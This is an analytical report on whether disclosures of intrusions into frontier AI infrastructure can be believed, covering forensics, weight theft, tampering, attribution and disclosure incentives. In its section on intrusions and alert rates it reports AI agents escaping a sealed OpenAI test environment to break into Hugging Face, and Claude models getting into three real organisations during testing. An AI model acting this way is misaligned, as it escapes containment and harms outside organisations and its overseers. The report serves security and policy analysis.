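# Credibility of Disclosures of Intrusions into Critical AI Infrastructure

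## What is disclosed, by whom, and what makes it believable

An AI developer or a government makes a disclosure when it tells anyone outside, such as a regulator, an ally, the people affected or the public, that someone has gained unauthorized access to the computers that run its AI systems. The subject here is whether outsiders have good reason to believe such disclosures when they concern the most capable AI systems. The same question arises when a developer or a government announces that nobody got in, because outsiders can seldom check that either.

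### Critical AI infrastructure and its legal status

Critical AI infrastructure means the data centres, chips, networks, training systems and stored models on which the most capable AI systems depend. Training a model adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying for training, but needs the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which RAND thinks the thief might infer from the weights, and computers to run the copy.

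"Critical infrastructure" is also an official label, and governments have been slow to apply it to AI. The United Kingdom designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of parliament by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026). Pinsent Masons' *Value of data centres to UK economy highlighted by government action* notes that they became the fourteenth sector with that status, alongside energy, health, transport and water. But the designation brought no security rules, and the UK Government's policy paper *Data centres*, updated in March 2026, acknowledged that the sector still had no minimum cyber security requirements.

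A Bill would supply them by making larger data centres an "essential service" under Ofcom, the communications regulator. The threshold would be one megawatt of computing equipment, or ten where the owner runs the site only for itself. *Cyber security*, an opinion piece by Miller, a security executive, reports that MPs were still debating the Bill in late November 2026. According to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the Bill includes data centres to match NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity directive.

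Singapore has moved faster, and on 7 October 2026 its parliament passed a licensing law for large data centres and amended its Cybersecurity Act. Most major data centres will now face incident-reporting rules similar to those for operators of critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. In substance, this is close to designating them as critical information infrastructure.

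By September 2026 the United States had not designated AI as a critical infrastructure sector, which a commentator regrets in SC Media's *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a month earlier the group Americans for Responsible Innovation had called for a designation, with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the lead. The group's definition of the sector includes frontier models, data centres and specialised hardware, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure*.

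The British Bill defines a data centre service as a physical structure with a hall for computing equipment, plus its power, cooling and security systems. A model stored on those machines may be the most valuable thing in the building, but the definition covers it only indirectly.

### Four events

Officials and journalists use "hack", "theft" and "attack" for at least four different events.

An **intrusion** is unauthorised access to a computer system, whether or not the intruder takes or changes anything. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a sealed OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. This was an intrusion as soon as the agents got in, even before anyone knew what they had touched. SC Media reports that the agents took 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days and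 used exposed credentials to get into accounts on four other public services.

**Exfiltration** is copying data out of a system without permission. By 2024 RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a model from Meta and another from the French company Mistral. Exfiltration does not require an intrusion, because an employee or business partner who is allowed to use a model's weights can still copy them out without permission. RAND's term "leaked" could include such cases.

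**Tampering** is an unauthorised change to a model, its training data, its instructions or the hardware it runs on. The standard example is data poisoning, in which someone plants bad examples in a dataset and a model trained on it gives wrong or unreliable outputs. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, report that researchers had shown this to be possible, but that attacks on AI systems had until then mostly occurred in research settings. They also found deep uncertainty about what counts as a weakness in an AI system. Wearing sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera makes it work less well, yet few people would call that an attack, and it alters nothing inside the system.

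**Distillation** is training one model on the outputs of another. It copies capabilities without taking the weights, and researchers routinely use it legitimately. According to CNN, the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA alleged in September 2026 that Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. The American developer Anthropic has similarly accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

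Many people would not call this an intrusion. According to Anthropic, the laboratories sent questions and Claude answered them, as it would for any customer. The alleged wrong is that the laboratories used false identities and evaded the company's terms of use and geographic limits. American officials still call it theft, but the accusation is not that someone in China now holds Claude's weights.

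### Three claims and four audiences

Suppose a laboratory announces that a foreign intelligence service broke into its network last spring and copied its newest model. The announcement contains three claims: that an intrusion happened, that the intruder copied the model, and that the intruder was that intelligence service. Security analysts call the third claim attribution.

Any of the three can be true while the others are false:

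- Somebody did break in, but it was a criminal gang and it got no further than the email server.
- The model has been copied, but by a departing employee who had legitimate access and wanted to start a company.
- The service did obtain something from the laboratory, but by distillation through paid accounts, so there was no break-in and it has no copy of the weights.

Each claim in a disclosure needs its own evidence. A login at three in the morning from an unknown IP address is decent evidence of an intrusion, but it reveals almost nothing about what the intruder copied. The address's apparent country is weak evidence of who the intruder was.

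The distillation dispute has the same structure. Anthropic can count exchanges in its own records, but it has to infer the connection between the accounts and three named laboratories, and showing harm takes separate evidence. When the American agencies described distillation as "the critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development, they were making a claim about damage that even a perfectly accurate count of exchanges would not establish.

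The audience for a disclosure also matters. A *regulator* may have the power to check it. Under the British Bill, Ofcom could demand information, inspect sites, interview staff and fine an operator that breaks its duties. An *ally*, such as a friendly government or a partner company, may see confidential evidence that the discloser would never publish, and may have its own information to compare with it. An *affected party* is someone the intrusion exposes to harm, typically a customer, who mostly needs to know what to do next. The UK Government argues for telling customers so that they can protect themselves. The *public* is everyone else, including the intruder, and usually gets a few paragraphs that it cannot test.

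One event can thus produce several disclosures of very different quality. A company that has published nothing may have given its regulator a full account weeks ago, or it may have told no one, and outsiders can't tell which.

### Credible, durable and verifiable

In this report, a statement is *credible* when its speaker would be much more likely to make it if it were true than if it were false. A disclosure is *durable* when its main claims survive denial, later evidence and changes in political interest. It is *verifiable* when someone other than its author can test it.

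A disclosure can be credible, verifiable or durable without being all three. A company that admits to losing its own model weights but shows no evidence may be quite credible, even though nobody can verify what it says. A verifiable claim may turn out to be wrong when somebody tests it. On the day of the announcement, people can at most guess whether a claim will be durable.

Judging a statement's credibility means comparing how likely someone would be to make it if it were true with how likely they would be to make it if it were false. People tend to forget the second possibility.

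A developer will say "we have found no evidence that anyone copied our model" if its model is safe, if the model was stolen but the limits of detection kept the developer from noticing, or if it knows about the theft and is willing to lie to keep it quiet. Since the statement is likely in all three situations, it should barely change anyone's opinion about whether the model was stolen. The second situation is the important one because it shows that even a sincere statement can have little credibility in this sense, since the developer would have made it whether or not a theft had occurred.

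A developer whose model has not been copied would ordinarily have little reason to say that it has, because the news would alarm its customers and investors. A developer is therefore much more likely to say "someone copied our model" if it is true, so the statement should make a listener considerably more confident that the copying happened. How confident also depends on how plausible the copying was beforehand, which is assessed numerically later in the report.

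A developer may have a motive to claim theft falsely, such as wanting the government to punish a foreign competitor or needing an excuse for a rival's sudden progress. A false claim is then less surprising, so even a true claim is less informative.

### Costless and costly statements

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, even if it is false. If the speaker also gains from being believed, he has a reason to make the statement whether or not it is true, so he is almost as likely to make it when it is false as when it is true. The listener then learns little beyond what the speaker wants people to think.

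A disclosure is doubtful only if it costs the company little to make and the company would gain by misleading people. A company that tells its customers to change their passwords spends almost nothing on the message, but it gains nothing if the change is unnecessary, so customers would be sensible to believe it.

A disclosure is more informative when making it would be riskier for a liar than for an honest speaker. An expensive press conference proves little, because a liar with a large budget can hold one too. Handing records to an independent examiner is stronger evidence, because it might embarrass an honest company but could expose a dishonest company's whole account as false. Giving names, dates and methods also carries a risk, because others might show any of these details to be false.

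In the public exchange over distillation in September 2026, for example, China's embassy in Washington said that China "firmly rejects" what it called American hype, and a foreign ministry spokesperson spoke of unfounded accusations. China would probably have said the same whether or not the campaigns took place, so the denial is very weak evidence that they did not. The American government also had an interest in being believed, because its Treasury Secretary was threatening sanctions and AI was on the agenda for a meeting of the two presidents that month. Its accusation alone is therefore also weak evidence that the campaigns took place.

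The American advisory's detail lifts it somewhat above that level. It names companies and describes their alleged route, a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", and CNN judged that it put more evidence behind the long-standing complaint. Anthropic's figures are more precise still, and the company had to concede that thousands of fraudulent accounts had got past its checks. But Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses and holds the records of those exchanges. Outsiders therefore have little to test its figure of 16 million against, which makes the precision less persuasive. On this evidence, it seems reasonable to give a fair amount of weight to the claim that large-scale querying took place, and to be more reserved about who directed it and how much they gained.

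### Why AI makes the problem harder

Ordinary cyberattacks often leave damage that anyone can see. Miller recalls that one attack closed the web shop of the retailer Marks & Spencer for weeks, and another halted production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for over a month. Neither company could plausibly have denied that something was wrong, and nobody had to rely on its word to know it.

Stealing a model by copying its weights leaves the original in place, so the developer's service runs as before and customers notice no difference. The thief can run the copy in private. The public therefore sees the same thing whether or not the theft happened, and has no visible disruption against which to check an announcement or a denial. Tampering can be nearly as hard to notice. Musser and colleagues point out that it is difficult to test the full range of inputs users might give an AI system, which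 means that a change affecting only a few of them could go undetected for a long time.

Most of the evidence that would settle whether a disclosure is true is inside the victim's own systems, which few outsiders can inspect. RAND accepts that AI companies hold a good deal of security information that they cannot responsibly share, since describing their defences would also help the next attacker. This is a good reason for withholding information, but a dishonest company can give it too. Government systems are no easier to inspect. Even with the British Bill in force, its duties would not cover data centre services that the intelligence agencies provide, or that handle secret and top secret data for the government, so an intrusion there would not have to be reported to Ofcom.

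## Establishing what was taken or changed

A company can disclose only what it has found out, and investigations usually follow the same order. After an alert, investigators check whether anyone got in, work out how far the intruder reached, look for proof that the intruder copied or altered anything, and only then try to identify the intruder. Each step requires records, such as logs, that the company was already keeping at the time of the intrusion. Missing records rarely end an investigation, but they limit what the company can honestly claim.

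### From alert to confirmed access

An alert can be an automated alarm, a customer's complaint or a stranger's offer to sell stolen data. Most alerts are false, even with a good detector, because real thefts are so rare compared with ordinary activity.

Suppose that a developer's systems handle 10,000 sessions (periods of logged-in use) in a month, and that 2 of them are thefts. The detector flags 90% of thefts and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sessions. On average it raises 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 correct alerts and 0.01 × 9,998 ≈ 100 false ones, so the share of alerts that are real is

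1.8 / (1.8 + 99.98) ≈ 1.8%.

A company that announced a theft at every alert would be wrong more than 98% of the time. If investigators put each flagged session through a second, equally accurate test with errors independent of the detector's, about 1.6 thefts and 1 innocent session would be flagged again, so roughly 62% of the sessions flagged twice would be real thefts. Confirmation should therefore draw on different records from those that triggered the alert, because a test that uses the same records will mostly repeat the detector's mistakes.

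Real ratios can be far more lopsided. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, reports that in July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 tests of its model Claude's hacking skills. It found three incidents in which Claude had got into a real organisation, or about one in every 47,000 tests. The intruder here was the developer's own model, but the arithmetic is the same. The detector in the example would have raised some 1,400 false alarms while finding those three incidents. The breaches went back to April, and nothing had raised an alert for three months. Anthropic discovered them only because OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted it to look, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI models hack into 3 outside groups during testing* (2026) also reports. It could still find the incidents in July because it had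 kept records of the tests.

To confirm access, investigators need login records, a history of the commands that each account ran and, ideally, copies of the affected machines made before anyone cleaned them up. Without these, they can't tell a false alarm from a careful intruder. Even with them, an intruder who logs in with a valid password looks much like an employee. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (Rani, Saha and Shukla, 2024) reports that the attackers in the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which the security firm FireEye discovered in December 2020, used legitimate credentials, stayed inside networks for several months and took data without triggering alarms. A 90% detection rate is an optimistic assumption for attackers this skilled.

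Sometimes a claimed data theft cannot be confirmed because the data is fake. On 23 June 2026, a claim appeared online that someone was selling a large set of data from Notion, a productivity software company. Pyykonen (2026) reports in Notion's *Security update (July ‘26)* that the company's security team and an outside partner examined the material and found it fabricated. This is Notion's own account, but the denial carried some risk because a seller with the real data could have refuted it by publishing a sample.

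### How far the intruder got

Scope means the machines, accounts and files that an intruder could have reached, and the smaller set that the intruder did reach. The permissions attached to each stolen password determine what the intruder could have reached. Only access logs, which record who opened which file and when, can show what the intruder opened. A company without access logs has to assume that the intruder opened everything the permissions allowed.

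In October 2026, the hosting platform Northflank told customers to assume that intruders had seen all their environment variables, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Environment variables are settings in which such platforms keep passwords and access keys. Such cautious advice may well overstate the damage, but customers who follow it are safe whether or not intruders saw the variables.

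The two breaches of Fireworks AI that autumn show how much an estimate of scope can change. Fireworks runs AI models for more than 10,000 corporate customers. On 6 October it found that someone had used internal credentials to reach environment variables in a limited number of accounts. Its bulletin, which *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) dates to 9 October, covered only the exposed keys. According to Infobae, Fireworks said it had found no evidence of access to models, training data or queries.

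Fireworks, which had hired Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 to investigate, revised that finding a month later, on 9 November. It said the intruders had also obtained account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The October statement was therefore wrong about what the intruders had reached, though it may have been sincere. Fireworks made it three days after detecting the intrusion, when investigators could hardly have read everything.

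The update also described a separate breach that began on 23 October, when attackers hit an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. A day later, they used the provider to reach those machines and ran what the company called "an unauthorized workload" (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). A person familiar with the matter said the attackers took tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

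Fireworks said that it detected this breach on the day it happened, but working out the scope took much longer. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* gives the sequence for Notion, one of the customers:

- On 2 November Fireworks warned of unauthorised access, and the early belief was that it involved only synthetic test data.
- On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer records might be among the files.
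- On 8 November, fifteen days after the breach, there was a final list.

The list included transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they came from fewer than 1% of workspaces and that nobody could trace most of them to a particular customer. On 3 November, before anyone told it that real records might be involved, Notion cut its connection to Fireworks and deleted all its files there. This was a sensible way to limit the harm, but unless someone had preserved copies first, it also removed material investigators would have wanted for working out what the intruders saw.

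A stolen key can also extend an intrusion beyond the company that lost it. Uber's own forensic investigation found that someone had used the compromised credentials to access Uber data, according to Cybernews' *Uber data breach exposes thousands of drivers’ licenses*. Inc. Russia reports that Uber is notifying almost 150,000 drivers. It also reports that an attacker obtained a key that the coding company Cursor had given to Fireworks, then used exposed credentials to publish a malicious Cursor extension. To learn all of this, Fireworks needed its customers' logs as well as its own.

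Such misuse can start days after the theft. Infobae reports that the security firm Wiz tracked two companies' keys stolen from one of the platforms attacked that autumn. Someone tested each key with a single query within 30 minutes. Heavy use began on the fourth day for one key, with about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, and after a week for the other. An investigator who checked on the second day would have found almost nothing and drawn the wrong conclusion.

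Fireworks itself reported a loss of model weights, but the loss was modest as far as anyone has shown. The models belonged to the hosting company's customers, and nobody has suggested that they included a leading laboratory's newest model. The word "incomplete" could describe either a half-trained model or a partial copy of a finished one.

### Whether anything was copied

Opening a file leaves different traces from sending a copy of it outside the organization. To prove that a copy was sent, investigators need records of how much data left each machine, when, and to what address. If the traffic was encrypted, they can learn its volume and destination from these records, but not its content. Even then, a terabyte sent at night from the machine that stores the weights to an unknown server is strong evidence that the weights were taken.

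The volume of data transferred is useful evidence because the most capable models are so large. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Transferring it would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

A thief with the faster connection can finish over a weekend. The slower one gives the company months to notice, and it may also let the company show that some thefts were impossible. Suppose the network limited outbound traffic from the weight storage to 1 megabit per second, and the intruder was inside for ten days. At most 108 gigabytes, or about 11% of the file, could have left by that route. The company could then say that nobody took the whole model through the network, and that conclusion would not depend on how thoroughly it had searched.

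That reasoning holds only if the limit was working at the time and covered every way out. The company must also know when the intruder arrived, or "ten days" is a guess. An intruder who comes in through a cloud provider, as happened at Fireworks, may find another way out, and an employee can carry a terabyte out on a pocket-sized drive. RAND notes that the size of the weights makes theft easier to monitor or prevent, but that a model's architecture is far smaller and an engineer can memorize it. A traffic limit therefore protects little besides the weights.

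The logs also have to last long enough. If a company keeps traffic records for 30 days and discovers the slow theft on the day the transfer ends, its records cover only about a third of it. If the company discovers the theft a month later, even a diligent search of its records will find nothing.

A company that reports no evidence of exfiltration has looked and found nothing, possibly because it had no records to search. To show that no exfiltration occurred, it needs evidence that would have been different if the copying had happened, such as complete traffic records with no large transfer in them, or a limit that made the transfer impossible.

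When a company finds no evidence that an intruder copied its model, how much that should reassure anyone depends on how likely its search was to detect a theft. The company would publish the same sentence whether that likelihood was high or low. Suppose an outsider initially sees a 20% chance that the model was copied, and the search has a 1% false alarm rate. If the search would have caught 90% of thefts, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2.5%. If it would have caught only 10%, the chance falls only to about 18.5%.

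Fireworks also said that it had no evidence of leaked prompts or outputs. 杨 reports that the company's service for running models does not store them by default, which supports the claim independently of the search because there would be no stored copies to steal. But that default does not cover everything that customers upload, and the files that Notion lost contained its users' queries and the AI's answers.

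The Washington Times (2024) reports an insider's account of a laboratory security official who dismissed worries about Chinese theft because no model resembling the laboratory's work had appeared in China. The insider was speaking to Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American federal agencies and had been interviewing insiders at leading laboratories about security. The official's inference works only if a thief would probably have released something recognisable. A state that had stolen a model for its own use would have good reason to keep quiet, and Gladstone's founders were puzzled that anyone expected otherwise. The story reached the newspaper at third hand and names no laboratory, so it is poor evidence of how common this reasoning was.

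### How good the defences are

The chance of catching a theft also depends on the thief. For that reason it helps to know what sort of attacker a company's defences can handle, and the usual scale is RAND's. RAND built it after interviewing 32 experts, among them government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies. It has five security levels, and each describes the attackers that a system could probably stop:

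1. amateurs;
2. professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort;
3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
4. most standard operations by the leading state hacking services;
5. most operations to which the very best of those services give top priority.

The levels are about stopping attackers, which is slightly different from detecting them afterwards. But every serious level includes monitoring, and an attacker who can defeat the other defences can often avoid or erase the logs too.

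In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on RAND's security scale. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. The newspaper also named one source, Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security. She said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted by Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Neither account attributes the ratings to RAND or describes what access the assessors had to the companies' systems. An assessor without access would have to rely on interviews and published policies, and might miss defences that a company keeps secret for good reason.

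Anthropic responded that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments. It had already conceded much of the substance in August. According to Gupta, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledged that the company's protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods, and added that the company did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level. A company gains little by falsely admitting such a weakness, so the admission is better evidence than the two anonymous sources, although the remark about competitors softens it.

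This affects how to read both companies' denials, though it doesn't show that anyone has stolen a model from either. If a developer at level 3 reports no sign that a criminal gang copied its weights, that is some evidence that no gang did. A report of no sign of theft by a foreign intelligence service is much weaker evidence, because the developer's defences are least likely to detect that kind of attacker.

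### Whether anything was altered

Tampering requires different evidence than theft does. A company can test whether a file was altered if it recorded the file's original state before the intrusion.

The usual way to check whether a model's weights were changed is with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the whole file. Changing one weight out of a trillion gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to alter the file and keep the old one. The company calculates the fingerprint when training ends and stores it somewhere an intruder cannot rewrite it, such as a tamper-evident log, in which later edits are detectable. After an intrusion, it calculates the fingerprint again. The file is unchanged if the two match. If they differ, the company still has to find out what changed and whether an engineer had a good reason for it.

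A company that never stored a fingerprint of its model file, or kept it on a machine the intruder controlled, has nothing reliable to compare the file against. It can test how the model behaves, but these tests can miss a change that affects only a few inputs. The company should also check the copy that is answering customers, because an intruder could leave the stored file alone and replace the running copy.

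Hugging Face faced this question in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are small applications that the company hosts). Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intruders had reached customer data. The statement about tampering is weak in the same way as "no evidence of exfiltration", but outsiders could test part of it. Anyone who had downloaded a model before the intrusion could compare that copy's fingerprint with that of the file now on the site.

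Comparing a model's weights with an earlier fingerprint does not reveal training data that was altered before the model was trained. If an intruder plants bad examples in a dataset in March and the company trains on it in April, the company will take its fingerprint in May from a model that already has the flaw. Every later comparison will match, because nobody has changed the weights since. SolarWinds' customers had a similar problem. The attackers had hidden code in the company's official software updates, so a customer who compared an update with the one SolarWinds had issued would have found them identical.

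To catch this kind of tampering, a developer needs fingerprints of the training data from when it was collected and a record of every later edit. Even these won't reveal the tampering if someone poisoned the data before the developer collected it, for instance on a public website. The developer also can't easily settle the matter by retraining on clean data and comparing the weights, because two large training runs seldom produce identical weights even without tampering.

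Another gap is the system prompt, the instructions that an operator writes and most chatbots receive before each conversation. Changing it can transform a chatbot's behaviour without altering the model's weights. In February 2025, users noticed that the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking for approval.

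In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI stated that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

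Thousands of people could see from Grok's answers that something had changed, but xAI's claim that the change was unauthorised is harder to check. An investigator would need a record of who made the edit, under which account, and who, if anyone, approved it. The precise time xAI gave suggests that it had such a record, but it neither published the record nor named the person. An embarrassed company has reason to blame a rogue employee whether or not there was one, so xAI's statement is only weak evidence that the edit was unauthorised. Publishing the prompts was an improvement because outsiders can now watch for changes, but they can't confirm that Grok is running the published text.

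### Who did it

Attribution comes last because it depends on the earlier findings. Analysts compare the intruder's software, servers, working habits and choice of targets with those of known groups. Rani and colleagues describe this process for the SolarWinds intrusion, which investigators traced to a group backed by Russia. If the victim has wiped its machines or its logs have expired, there may be little left to compare except an internet address, which may not be the intruder's own. The company can still report the intrusion, but it should not name a culprit.

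Incomplete evidence can support some claims about an intrusion but not others. Wiz found that the same version of the same program had examined both of the stolen keys it followed, which suggests a common tool or a common buyer, but it did not find enough evidence to attribute all of the autumn's attacks to a single group. Fireworks said that evidence linked a criminal group to its breach of 6 October but, according to Claims Journal, did not say who was responsible for its breach of 24 October.

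## Deciding whether to speak: the incentives to conceal, disclose or exaggerate

After investigators report on an intrusion, someone senior has to decide who else to tell. Unless the law settles the matter, they can stay silent, warn a few parties privately, tell the public, or claim more than the investigators found. Outsiders can better interpret what the speaker announces and leaves out if they know how each choice would help or harm the speaker.

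### What each choice gains and costs

| Choice | Developer gains | Developer risks | Victim government gains | Victim government risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | No alarm among customers or investors; time for repairs | Heavier losses and lawsuits if someone else reveals the intrusion | Secret sources stay secret; no pressure to retaliate; a calmer summit | Public outcry if the press finds out; other targets remain unwarned |
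| Private notice | Help from agencies; customers can replace stolen keys | Leaks; documents that a court may later demand | Allies can compare evidence and protect themselves | Leaks; allies may work out how it knows |
| Public disclosure | Control over timing; a reputation for candour | Lower valuation, lost customers, lawsuits | A case for sanctions; a warning to every target | Exposed sources; an appearance of weakness if no response follows |
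| Overstatement | An excuse for a rival's progress; a case for restricting that rival | Lost trust; liability for misleading investors | Support for sanctions or a bigger budget | Disbelief at the next warning; conflict with a country over something it did not do |

Disclosing an intrusion lowers a listed company's share price, while a private developer raises less at its next funding round or loses a large customer. These losses come soon and are fairly certain, whereas concealment hurts the developer only if the intrusion comes to light. Much of the harm from concealment falls on customers, who could have protected themselves if they had been told. The executives who decide may also own shares. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading at companies that were withholding news of a cyberattack. Managers were less likely to trade where state law clearly required them to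 report.

Governments can lose an intelligence source by disclosing a theft, a problem few companies have. If an intelligence service learned of the theft by reading the thief's messages, publishing the details prompts the thief to change how he communicates. A government may therefore say nothing about a theft it is certain happened, or announce the theft but withhold its best evidence.

Naming a foreign culprit also raises the question of how the government will respond. When North Korean hackers broke into Sony Pictures in 2014, the United States had no comparable target in North Korea to retaliate against, and it settled for public blame and largely symbolic sanctions. A government with no good response may prefer to complain in private, especially before a summit it wants to succeed. But an accusation before a summit can also give the accuser something to bargain with. The American advisory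 on distillation came out in September 2026, the same month as the two presidents' meeting, so an approaching summit does not reliably keep governments quiet.

A speaker has an incentive to exaggerate an intrusion when it wants someone else to act. A developer may want a rival punished, and an agency might describe a failed intrusion as a narrow escape shortly before a vote on its budget. Outsiders discount the accused party's denials, so the speaker has more to fear from being contradicted by its own employees, its allies or any investigator who later sees the records.

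### Why silence ought to be bad news

Economists have studied a simpler version of this choice, in which the speaker can hide facts but cannot lie. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman decides which facts about his product to report, and the buyer can check anything he reports. Milgrom proved that the salesman will reveal everything relevant to the purchase, and Sanford Grossman reached the same result by essentially the same argument.

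Suppose that outsiders could score the outcome of an intrusion from 0 (a hostile state has the developer's newest model) to 1 (proof that nothing was copied), and that every score is equally likely. If only developers scoring above 0.9 spoke, outsiders would assume that a silent developer had the average score of the rest, 0.45. A developer with a score of 0.8 would then do better by proving it. But if everyone above 0.45 speaks, the average among the silent falls to about 0.23, and developers above that level have a reason to speak too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by speaking. Outsiders then assume that any silent developer has a score of 0.

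Milgrom pointed out that this requires a lot of the buyer, who must be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." He also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman can then report the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the weakest fact reported. A developer writing a four-paragraph announcement can similarly select the most favourable facts, even if every sentence is true.

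### Why silence is often ambiguous

Unravelling depends on outsiders knowing that the speaker has something to reveal. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) and *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) drop that assumption. A developer that detected its model leaving the network and a developer that kept no logs may both say nothing. Outsiders who cannot tell them apart have no reason to assume the worst of both, so the developer with bad news gets some benefit of the doubt.

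Suppose again that scores run from 0 to 1, and let *p* be the probability that the developer has evidence it could show. Otherwise it knows nothing and cannot prove this, so it stays silent. An informed developer hides any score below some threshold *t*. A developer that scores exactly *t* must be indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so outsiders' estimate of a silent developer's score must also equal *t*.

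Uninformed developers are a fraction 1 − *p* of the total, and their average score is 0.5. Developers hiding bad news are a fraction *p* × *t*, and because their scores lie evenly between 0 and *t*, their average is *t*/2. The average over all silent developers is therefore

*t* = [(1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *p* × *t* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *p* × *t*].

Multiplying out gives *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution is

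*t* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*.

If the developer has a 50% chance of being informed, *t* is 0.41, so it hides the worst 41% of outcomes. If the chance is 90%, *t* falls to 0.24. As *p* approaches 1, *t* approaches 0 and unravelling returns.

An outsider can also use the formula to judge how suspicious to be of silence. The probability of silence is √(1 − *p*), and the share of silent developers that are hiding bad news is 1 − √(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.5, about 71% of developers are silent and 29% of those are hiding bad news. At *p* = 0.9, only 32% are silent, but 68% of those are hiding bad news. Silence from a developer with excellent monitoring therefore deserves much more suspicion than silence from a careless one. If a developer tells outsiders before any incident which records it keeps and for how long, they can estimate *p* better and learn more from its later silence.

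Jung and Kwon also describe how concealment can come to light. When investors learn bad news from another source, they may fear something worse than the truth, so a manager who had stayed silent gains by proving that things are not so bad. If he can prove this immediately, he probably had the information all along.

### Where the model fails

The model assumes that disclosure has no cost. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* describes an older alternative in which everybody knows that the manager is informed, but disclosure has a fixed cost. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and disclosure costs *c*, the manager hides every score below 2*c*. If publishing the evidence costs a developer 0.1 on that scale, for example because it would help the next attacker, the developer hides scores below 0.2 even though everybody knows that it is informed.

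Managers in the model also care only about what outsiders think today. Real managers release bad news more often than such models predict. Smith suggests that some do so because they want a reputation for being forthcoming, and others because they fear lawsuits over delay. These motives should make a developer's silence somewhat less suspicious than the formula implies.

The assumptions fit states much less well:

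- *The speaker cannot lie.* A government can publish an accusation with no evidence attached and say that the evidence is classified.
- *Speaking costs a fixed amount or nothing.* For an intelligence service the cost depends on the evidence, and the most convincing item may be the one that would expose an irreplaceable source.
- *Outsiders know how likely the speaker is to be informed.* What a state can detect is itself a secret, so foreign observers have only a rough idea of *p*.
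- *The speaker faces one audience and wants to look good to it.* A government may want its own voters to feel safe, its allies to feel alarmed and the intruder to feel watched, all on the same day.

A government that wants sanctions would like outsiders to believe the worst, so its incentives are the reverse of a developer's. If it has a 50% chance of being informed (*p* = 0.5), it would publish any theft in the most severe 59% of outcomes and hide the milder ones. A developer with the same chance of being informed would hide the most severe 41%. Given identical evidence of a catastrophic theft, the government would therefore want to publish it and the developer would want to hide it. When a government is openly looking for a reason to punish a rival and discloses no theft, its silence is mild evidence that it cannot prove a serious one. This evidence is weaker if proof would expose a source.

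### How companies have behaved

The best evidence on concealment comes from ordinary cyberattacks. In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (2018), Amir, Levi and Livne sorted 276 attacks from 2010 to 2015 on 156 listed American companies by how investors found out. In 143 cases, the company announced the attack before outsiders discovered it or at the same time. In 47 cases, outsiders discovered an attack that the company had known about for at least two days and not disclosed. In the remaining 86, outsiders discovered the attack and the company then said it was immaterial.

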